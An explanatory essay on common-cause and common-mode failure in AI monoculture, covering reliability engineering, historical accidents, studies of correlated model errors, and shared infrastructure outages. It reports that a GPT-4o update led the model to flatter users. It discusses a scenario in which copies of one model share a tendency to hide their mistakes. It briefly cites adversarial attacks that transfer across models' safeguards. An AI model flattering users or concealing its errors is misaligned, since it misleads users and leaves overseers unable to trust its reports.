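# Single points of failure and common-mode failure in AI monoculture

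## How one shared cause defeats several backups

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same AI model, or on models that share components. It arises because a few companies build the leading foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted for many uses. An employer that screens job applicants and a hospital that sorts patients' messages may have no dealings with each other but still depend on the same model, running in the same data centre on chips from the same maker. A fault in the model or a power cut at the data centre then affects both at once.

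Reliability engineers have studied this kind of dependence for decades, mostly in reactors, rockets and aircraft. They call a part whose failure alone stops the whole system a single point of failure. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means having more than one part able to do the same job, so that one can fail without loss. But redundancy is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several parts meant to back each other up, as when a flood drowns one pump's motor and shorts out the controls of its backup. If the parts also fail in the same way, as when two copies of a program crash on the same input, it is a common-mode failure.

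*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on software failures in digital control systems, divides a common-cause failure into a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism", the link through which the cause reaches more than one component. An engineer can act on either one. If the cause is a flood, which the engineer can't prevent, putting the second pump on higher ground can stop the flood from reaching both pumps.

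### Finding the one-event route

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out what can go wrong with a system, how bad the result would be and how likely it is. One of its main tools is the fault tree, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top and works down to the failures that could produce it, joining them with logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen.

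Take a bank that checks payments for fraud with model A and keeps model B, from another vendor, as a fallback. The bank reaches both through one cloud provider, C. On a first sketch the tree has a single AND gate, since checking stops only if A and B are both down. But A is unavailable if A itself breaks or if C is down, and the same goes for B. Filled in properly, the tree reads

(A or C) and (B or C), which simplifies to C or (A and B).

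C appeared twice in the tree, once under each model, and the algebra has factored it out into a separate term. Engineers call each of the resulting combinations a minimal cut set, meaning a set of failures that together cause the outcome but would not if any one of them were missing. The minimal cut sets here are {A, B} and {C}. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member, so engineers can find such points by listing the minimal cut sets and picking out those that contain only one failure.

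The method finds a shared cause only if the analyst includes it in the fault tree. The analyst will probably include the cloud provider, because it appears on the bank's invoices. But if both vendors trained their models on the same mislabelled fraud cases, a list of the system's parts would not reveal that flaw. Risk analysts draw the dependencies they know about as separate events and use a numerical estimate to account for the rest.

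### The arithmetic of a shared cause

That number, in its simplest form, is the beta factor (β): the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause which also disables its backups. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, sets out the model in its handbook for risk analysts. Let Q be the probability that a part fails when called on. The model splits Q into an independent portion and a common-cause portion:

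Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Two such parts in parallel can be lost in two ways. Both can fail separately, with probability (1 − β)Q multiplied by itself, or the shared cause can strike and take both, with probability βQ. Adding the two routes gives the probability that the system fails:

Q(system) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

The sum is approximate because it counts twice the rare occasions on which both things happen.

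Suppose each part fails once in a thousand demands, so Q = 0.001, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, so β = 0.1. An analyst who assumed independence would square Q and get 0.000001, or one in a million. With the shared cause, the first term is 0.0009² = 0.00000081 and the second is 0.0001. The total is about 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, nearly all of it from the second term. That is about a hundred times the analyst's estimate.

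A third identical part changes the first term to a cube and leaves the second alone:

| Identical parts | System failure probability if independent | System failure probability with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0001008 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.0001000 |

Adding the third part lowers the risk by less than one per cent, because no number of identical copies can bring it below βQ. If the parts failed independently, the third would have made the system a thousand times safer. Halving β to 0.05 would cut the two-part system's risk roughly in half, so money for a third copy is better spent on finding out what the first two share.

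For two parts, assuming independence understates the system's risk by a factor of roughly β divided by Q, as long as β is well above Q. The error therefore grows as the parts become more reliable. With parts that fail once in a thousand demands, a β of only 0.001 doubles the system's risk. With parts that fail once in ten, a β of 0.1 raises the risk from 0.01 to about 0.018, which is less than double. An AI model may be wrong on one hard question in ten but unreachable only once in several thousand requests, so the same β would make the bank underestimate outages by a much larger factor than wrong answers.

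The floor also depends on the beta-factor model's assumption that a shared cause always takes out every part in the group. Real causes sometimes spare one. The NRC's handbook notes that US plant operators have mostly replaced the model with finer ones for this reason, and keeps it for cases where data are scarce or a simple approach will do. One of the finer models adds a second fraction, γ, for the share of common-cause failures reaching two parts that also reach a third. Setting γ to 1 gives the beta-factor result. With γ = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the three-part system fails with a probability of about 0.00005, half the figure in the table. A third copy therefore helps if there is reason to think that a shared cause might miss it. There may be such a reason for three pumps in three rooms, but there is none for three copies of one program given the same input.

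### Browns Ferry and Ariane 501

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a lit candle to look for air leaks where electric cables passed through a wall. A draught pulled the flame into the combustible foam that sealed the opening. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*, the fire burned for almost seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The plant had two sets of safety equipment so that either could do the job, but one fire could reach the cables of both. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that circuits serving both sets failed and that control-room lights gave false indications.

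The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the order of events at Unit 1. Operators shut the reactor down at 12:51 p.m. Three minutes later they lost electrical boards that fed its cooling systems, and at about 1 p.m. the main steam valves closed, cutting off the steam that drove the feedwater pumps. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the operators still had to get water to the fuel. They opened relief valves to lower the pressure enough for the condensate booster pumps, part of the plant's ordinary machinery, to supply water. At 6 p.m. the relief valves also failed closed, leaving only the control-rod drive pumps to supply water until the operators regained control of the valves at 9:50 p.m.

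Sources differ somewhat on how close this came to disaster. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a series for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, stressed that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems. In its record, the NRC stressed that the water never fell below 1.22 metres above the fuel (the normal level is 5.08 metres), that the water supply was adequate throughout, and that further alternatives were available. The two accounts are compatible because the planned backups failed, but equipment that nobody had designated as a backup kept the fuel covered.

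Ariane 501, the first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, shows the same weakness in software. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside as a standby, with identical hardware and software. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after ignition, both stopped, and the rocket broke up within seconds. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry board, traces the chain of events back to a failed conversion of a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one. The number was larger than 32,767, the most the 16-bit format can hold. Engineers had written the code for Ariane 4, whose early flight path involved much less horizontal speed.

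The standby unit failed first, because of a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. The active unit failed for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later, so the rocket's main computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer then processed a diagnostic pattern from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position.

Both units were physically intact, but each shut itself down because its specification required the processor to stop on any detected error. The board attributed that rule to the Ariane programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware faults. Stopping and handing over to the other unit is sensible when a chip fails at random, but a design fault is present in both units. For this error β was 1, so any number of additional identical units would also have stopped.

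Browns Ferry was a common-cause failure in which different equipment failed in different ways. Ariane 501 was a common-mode failure, in which identical units failed in the same way. An AI service can suffer either kind. A data-centre outage that takes down several unrelated models resembles Browns Ferry, and one model that gives a thousand customers the same wrong answer resembles Ariane 501.

### Defences, and the trouble with β

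Engineers defend against shared causes mainly by separation, diversity and staggered changes. Separation means keeping backups physically or electrically apart. After Browns Ferry, the NRC made it a legal requirement. The rule, quoted in the Federal Register (2011), covers redundant cables that run through the same fire area. The accepted ways to protect one set include a barrier rated to withstand fire for three hours, or a gap of more than 20 feet with nothing combustible in between. Separation can also introduce a new shared part, such as the barrier material. When the NRC tested barrier materials in full-scale fires, the ones used to protect cables did not perform as designed, and it had to contact 11 plants that used one of them, Hemyc.

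Diversity means building the backups differently, in the hope that they will not fail on the same inputs. It addresses the Ariane problem, which separation would not have solved, since the two units could have sat at opposite ends of the rocket and still stopped together. Diversity would have done little at Browns Ferry, where different machines depended on cables exposed to the same fire.

Staggering means updating or repairing one backup and watching it for a while before changing the next, so that a bad change shows up while a good copy is still running. A related precaution is to avoid risky work while the system is in use. Two weeks after the fire, the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) observed that the accident seemed to have come from modifications to an operating unit, and told every licensed plant to review its policy on postponing such work until a shutdown. For an AI service, the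 equivalent is to move some traffic to a new model version while keeping the old one available.

All of these lower β, and measuring β would show by how much. In principle, an analyst can estimate it by logging one part's failures and dividing the number that its twin shared by the total. If 5 failures out of 50 were shared, β is about 0.1. The NRC and the Idaho National Laboratory do this on a large scale for the nuclear industry. They maintain a database of common-cause events at US commercial plants, which staff classify and code so that analysts can estimate the parameters. Where there is no such record, analysts use judgement. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has a procedure for deriving β from features of the design.

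Counting failures is a poor way to estimate β when shared failures are rare. With the numbers used above, a shared failure occurs once in 10,000 demands, so an operator would need about 50,000 demands to see five. Even then, five shared failures out of 50 would be compatible with a true β anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent. If none of 20 failures were shared, β could still be nearly 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

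A worse problem, which more data of the same kind would not fix, is that β describes a set of parts under particular conditions. The inquiry board noted that the Ariane software had worked well on Ariane 4, so an engineer who estimated β for this error from those flights would have put it near zero. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) made a similar admission in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, writing that many things the fire had made evident about the plant "were not evident previously". A low β from past operation gives some reassurance about operation under the same conditions, but very little about a new kind of input.

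Shared failures are easier to measure in AI models than in pumps, because a tester can put tens of thousands of questions to two models in an afternoon and count how many both get wrong. But the test questions may differ from those users ask, as Ariane 4's flights differed from Ariane 5's.

### From cornfields to software to AI

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop, or a single variety of it, over a wide area. In the standard cautionary example, a fungus called southern corn leaf blight destroyed roughly 15 per cent of the American corn harvest in 1970. Farmers had planted many hybrids under many brand names, but most shared an inherited trait that made them vulnerable to the fungus. Breeders had introduced the trait, a form of male sterility, to save the labour of removing tassels by hand. The National Academy of Sciences (1972), in *Genetic Vulnerability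 of Major Crops*, found that other American crops were similarly uniform. The corn case fits AI better than a field of identical plants would, because AI products with different names can also share an important component.

Computer scientists borrowed the idea in the 1990s. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compared the uniformity of computers with the variety that protects living populations, and proposed varying each copy of a program automatically so that one attack would not work on all of them. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer et al., 2003), a paper by seven security specialists, brought the argument to a wider public. It focused on Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on almost every desktop computer. An attacker who found one flaw could therefore use it nearly everywhere, as that year's worms had done. The paper called on governments to force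 some variety, for instance by keeping any one operating system to no more than half of the machines in a critical industry.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, objected that this treated one kind of attack as the whole problem. Many break-ins exploit badly configured systems, and a uniform system is easier to configure well and keep that way. For attacks on flaws in the code itself, they favoured something close to the 1997 proposal, a single product whose copies differ automatically in their internal layout. In the engineers' terms, they hoped to lower β without paying for a second product. The objection is a good one, but varying the layout does not protect against a flaw that works whatever the layout, and for such flaws Geer and colleagues' case still stands.

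On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws (*PHP rushes out emergency patches*, The Next Web, October 2026). Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, TechTarget, December 2026). A broadcaster and an encyclopaedia's publisher have little in common, but both had to react to the same flaws. The shared software also meant that one project could write the fixes for everybody. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on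 purpose, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, SC Media UK, October 2026). The episode is good evidence of how far a shared flaw can reach, but weaker evidence of how much harm such a flaw does when the fix is quick.

Kleinberg and Raghavan, and later Bommasani and colleagues, applied the term "monoculture" to algorithms that make decisions about people. The term brought with it an assumption that was easy to make about cornfields and Windows desktops, that things that look uniform will fail together and things that look varied will not. Both parts of this assumption need checking for AI models, because two models from rival companies may make the same mistakes and two products built on one model may make different ones. Anyone analysing a set of AI deployments has to find out first whether the models fail together,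 then what they share that could cause this, and then whether the benefits of diversity outweigh its drawbacks.

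## Testing whether different models fail independently

Two models fail independently if a failure by one makes a failure by the other no more likely. To test this, an analyst counts the inputs that both models get wrong and compares that count with the number expected under independence. If model A misses 100 of 1,000 questions and model B misses 80, the expected number missed by both is 100 × 80 / 1,000 = 8. If both actually miss 40, B is a much worse backup than its 8 per cent overall error rate suggests, because it fails on 40 per cent of the questions A misses.

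Software engineers tested whether programs written by different people fail independently long before anyone ran such a test on AI models. They wanted to know whether N-version programming works, which means writing several programs separately from one specification and taking the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, proposed it with a colleague in 1978. The method might avoid failures like that of Ariane 501, where both units ran the same flawed code. If three programs each fail once in a thousand inputs, and fail independently, a majority of them will fail about three times in a million.

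### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 trial cases before it ran on a million random ones. It failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

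Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed more than once in a thousand cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. A shared teacher can't explain this, because the shared faults appeared at both universities. One fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students checked whether the angle between the points was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those cases.

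Avizienis and several former students objected that the classroom programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked casually and had not done real N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than the critics' own, and that the critics had never tested whether failures were independent. They added that a NASA-led group, using programs developed by a method close to the critics', had since also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

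The reply also gives figures that are more favorable to N-version programming than the dispute suggests. On average, a single program failed 0.0007 of the time, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed 0.00004 of the time. Voting made failure about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.000001, so assuming independence still understates the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

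### Why separate work produces shared failures

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained how programmers working independently can write programs that fail on the same inputs. They assumed only that some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a separately written version fails on input x. Two versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because nothing connects them once the input is fixed. Averaging over all inputs gives

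P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the baseline for versions that fail independently. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In practice, some inputs are harder than others, so the versions do worse than the baseline.

Suppose θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.001 on 90 per cent of inputs and 0.1 on the other 10 per cent. The mean is 0.0009 + 0.01 = 0.0109, so if failures were independent, both versions would fail together with probability 0.0109² = 0.00011881. The true probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010009, about 8.4 times as high. This is because, when the first version fails, there is a more than 90 per cent chance that the input was a hard one, and the second version fails on a tenth of hard inputs. An engineer who logged these failures would estimate a beta factor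 of about 0.09, even though no external event, such as a flood or fire, had affected either version.

The result assumes that the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption and considered versions built by deliberately different methods, where an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. A covariance then replaces the variance, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that this covariance can be negative. If the second method in the example also has trouble with a tenth of the inputs, but a different tenth, the probability of joint failure falls to about 0.00002, less than a fifth of what independence predicts.

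So a backup can fail alongside the first system less often than it would if their failures were independent. But the backup has to be strong where the first system is weak, and having a different author doesn't ensure that. Someone buying AI models would have to test whether a rival company's model fails on different tasks.

### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification from the 1980s, word for word, to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs themselves. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases.

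On a million further cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. The pooled comparison understates how much their failures overlapped, because one program failed 10,469 times and so raised the expected number. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the figures were 419 and 2.7. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 81 had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

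The most common shared fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, as the specification requires. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will cover them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous, but these call for different remedies. They found a real ambiguity over how to compare angles, which a rewrite would remove. The circle clause seems clear enough, but the agents got it wrong, much as the students had with their straight lines.

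They then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group vote. The mean number of failures in a million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program accounts for 218 of the 387. Without it, the other 47 programs average about 173.

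The published counts of failures that remained after voting are almost exactly what one would get if 18 of the programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group containing two of those 18 would fail on all 419, and no group did worse than that. Voting therefore protected well against picking one terrible program, but gave little protection against a mistake that more than a third of the programs shared.

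Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied many small tasks, whereas Ron and colleagues had studied a single larger task. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. They then measured how much of the improvement expected from independent failures was achieved by majority voting. Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of that improvement, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. The share of problems solved without any error rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five.

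Their comparison of ways to diversify is probably the most useful part for a practitioner:

| How the three programs were chosen | Share of the promised gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 |
| Different models | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 |
| Different programming languages | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 |

Adding a second model clearly helps more than running the first one again, while rewording the prompt hardly helps. But no combination beat the best single model, which solved 98 per cent of the problems on which its programs passed the basic tests. A buyer should therefore check whether one good model would cost no more than three middling ones. The study left out the largest models of its time, so its percentages may not hold for the models companies use now.

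More copies of one model run into a limit much like the floor that the beta factor sets. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, used a standard formula for how many independent forecasters a group of N is worth when the errors of any two have correlation ρ:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies of a small Llama model, the correlation ρ was 0.70, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Under the formula, adding more copies can't raise this number above 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so the correlations may be higher than in ordinary use.

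### When the wrong answers match

Two models that fail on the same question may still give different wrong answers. This is better than giving the same one, because users can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong, whereas they can mistake matching answers for confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both missed, using records from two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions.

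Kim and colleagues found that when two models on the Helm leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The leaderboard had 71 models and four choices per question, so picking at random among the three wrong choices would give one third. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picking. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9 per cent of their shared errors, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

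Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy seems to conflict with that of Nogueira and colleagues, whose stronger models had failures that overlapped less with those of other models. But the two studies used different tasks and measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test, while Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models failed and checked whether their answers matched. Two strong models could fail together rarely and still give the same wrong answer nearly every time they do.

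The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If both are wrong on 3 per cent of questions and match on 60 per cent of those, they give the same wrong answer on 1.8 per cent of all questions. An operator needs both numbers. The 3 per cent is how often the backup will fail along with the main model, and the 1.8 per cent is how often comparing their answers will miss the error.

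### How much to blame on hard questions

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenged the baselines behind such findings. If a baseline ignores question difficulty, models appear to agree more than expected wherever they pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, even if they have nothing else in common. They therefore used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. They used these estimates to predict how often each model should be right, and counted only the remaining correlation as excess agreement.

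Allowing for differences in question difficulty greatly reduced the excess on both leaderboards. For some pairs of models, the excess went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This offers no reassurance because the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question counts as hard when many models miss it. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will label the questions they all miss as hard and find no excess correlation. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting the method to OpenAI's models alone. The correlation among them fell to the level of noise, then came back as they added other companies' models. They also proved that for any pattern of answers, some sufficiently flexible baseline will explain all of the correlation.

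Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the models on HELM were close to independent once difficulty was accounted for, or were too alike for the method to detect their dependence. They concluded that some monoculture was present on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at.

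Someone who relies on a backup can plan with the raw joint-failure rate, the share of all inputs on which both systems fail, without settling this question. In the worked example from Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficulty accounts for all of the joint failure, so a baseline that allows for difficulty would show no excess. The second version would still fail on 9 per cent of the inputs on which the first fails, compared with the 1 per cent that independence predicts. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs: operationally, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input".

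The right remedy depends on why the models fail together. If two models share a base model and fail for that reason, a third with a different origin may help. A model from another vendor probably won't help if the question is hard for anything trained on text. The operator then needs a different method, such as a calculation, a database lookup or asking a person.

Like β, the raw joint-failure rate holds only for the mix of inputs on which it was measured. In the worked example, the rate doubles when the share of hard inputs rises from 10 to 20 per cent, so a hospital or bank should measure it on a sample of its own cases.

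### Seventeen questions that every model missed

With more than two models, the joint-failure rate of every pair does not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each miss half of the questions, and each pair misses a quarter together, as independence predicts. All three could miss the same quarter of the questions, with exactly one missing each remaining question. Alternatively, exactly two could miss each question in three quarters of the test, with none missing the rest. The pairwise rates are the same in both cases, but all three models are wrong on 25 per cent of questions in the first and on none in the second.

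Chen, in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), measured the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. This rate limits the accuracy of any system that works by choosing one of the models' answers. If it is 5 per cent, no method of voting or routing questions can be right more than 95 per cent of the time.

In June 2026 Chen reported results for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. This looked like good evidence of a blind spot common to the whole industry.

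An audit then traced all 17 to errors in the evaluation. In 16 cases the grading was at fault, for instance because the reference answer, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", was in a form that no response could match. In the last, a model's answer had been cut short. The corrected count, published in September, was 0 of 330. Chen had also first found that all the models missed 10 of 79 hard science questions when asked without multiple-choice options, but most of those 10 made no sense without the options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that did make sense without them.

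Zero all-wrong cases out of 330 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The result is also for a pool of 67 models, and hardly any business runs that many. If a firm uses two of them, both will be wrong at least as often as all 67 are, and possibly much more often.

The original mistake was easy to make because a faulty answer key produces the same pattern as a common-mode failure. As an analyst adds models to a pool, questions that every model really gets wrong become rarer, since each added model may get some of them right. No model can match an impossible reference answer, so questions with faulty keys make up a growing share of those that every model misses. Faulty keys could also explain part of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models. If the key to a multiple-choice question is wrong, every model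 that gets the question right will choose the same answer and be marked wrong. To check for faulty keys, someone who knows the subject can answer, without looking at the key, each question that every model missed. This takes little work, at least for a list as short as Chen's.

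## Tracing what AI deployments share: models, computing and overseers

A joint-failure rate shows how often a backup fails along with the main system, but not why. To find out why, an analyst lists what each deployment depends on and looks for anything that more than one deployment shares. The list can include the model, the data centres that run it, the factories that make the chips and the bodies that oversee the developers. For each of these, the analyst needs to know what would fail together, how fast, and what would still work.

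### One set of weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they govern how it responds to any input. Products built on the same model start from the same weights. A tutoring app and a legal search tool may add their own instructions or extra training, but both will have any weakness in the weights unless those additions happen to remove it.

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows how quickly one change can reach a model's users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The model began to flatter users and to endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check.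 OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, much as engineers stagger changes to backups, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and it released the update. A staggered release does little to catch a fault that users like, so tying a product to a fixed version is a better defence here. OpenAI offers developers dated versions of its models that do not change when ChatGPT does, and a product built on one of them could carry on as before.

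As with the PHP flaws, one repair reached everybody when OpenAI restored an earlier version for all ChatGPT users. This is a strong argument for sharing when people notice a fault quickly and can undo it, but a much weaker one when the harm comes before anyone notices.

Switching models does not always remove a weakness, because some attacks work across models from different developers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that text designed to defeat the safeguards of openly available models also worked on some commercial ones. A company that keeps a second vendor's model in reserve should therefore test both models against the same attacks.

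*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents built on a few similar models could fail in correlated ways. Suppose training has a 1 per cent chance of giving a model a tendency to hide its mistakes. Among 10,000 separately trained agents whose chances are independent, about 100 would have the tendency, and the other 9,900 could help to catch them. With 10,000 copies of one model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has it and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average number of agents with the tendency is 100 either way, but if the copies have it, there may be no sound agents to check them. The copies could all fail without coordinating, because the same weights tend to produce similar behaviour in similar situations.

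Copies of a model share its tendencies, but copies with different instructions might not all act on them, so the case where either every copy acts on a tendency or none does is an extreme. Sharing also makes inspection easier, because a tester who finds a tendency in one copy has found it in all of them. But a company that has one copy review another's work should not count the reviewer as an independent check.

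### Three services down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for many of their users. The companies' reports give the following times, in Pacific Time:

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | about 6:30 a.m. | about 10:07 a.m. | An outage at a Memphis data centre |
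| ChatGPT | about 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. (main fault), 9:55 a.m. (all errors) | A routing error |

The length of the overlap depends on what counts as being down. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives OpenAI's times for the routing error, which lasted 34 minutes, and the other two services had problems throughout. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, used the companies' full incident records and got 93 minutes, which includes a period when Claude had partly recovered. By 8:25 a.m. only two Claude models still had problems, according to updates from Anthropic, Claude's developer, collected in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

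Having several suppliers did not protect everyone. 9to5Google reported that Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from different companies, had an outage because Grok and Claude were both down.

The Memphis data centre is the best lead on why Claude and Grok began having trouble within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to both Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is one of those partners. In May 2026 it agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the Memphis site, whose chips SpaceXAI owns, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

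One difficulty with this explanation is that Grok may not run at Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that SpaceX rented out the site because it had trouble connecting it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away and using it for Grok. If Anthropic has the whole of Colossus 1 and Grok runs elsewhere, a fault confined to that site would have affected Claude but not Grok. To take down both, the fault must have reached more than one site, or Grok must still have depended on Colossus 1 for something. SpaceXAI also has other customers, including Google and Cursor, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (2026), so the apology may not have referred to Anthropic. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related to Memphis.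 Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause 15 minutes after it began investigating, but publicly described it only as an infrastructure issue.

A shared cloud or network provider could explain all three outages. 9to5Google suggested Microsoft's Azure, which all three companies use and which also had a spike in user complaints. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were "operating normally", according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Complaints are weak evidence because users often can't tell which company's equipment has failed. Google's Gemini also had a spike in complaints that morning, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's service history.

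Infrastructure providers sometimes cause outages like these. On 23 July 2026, a failure during network maintenance at one of OpenAI's providers disrupted ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface that other companies use to reach OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026). A smaller provider without a public status page could therefore have been involved on 3 September, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

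ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour after the others', which fits the theory that users of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* added that software automatically resending failed requests may have increased the load on other providers. Such a cascade can happen without a large shift in users. If three services of equal size each run at 70 per cent of capacity and one fails, splitting its users evenly between the other two raises both to 105 per cent.

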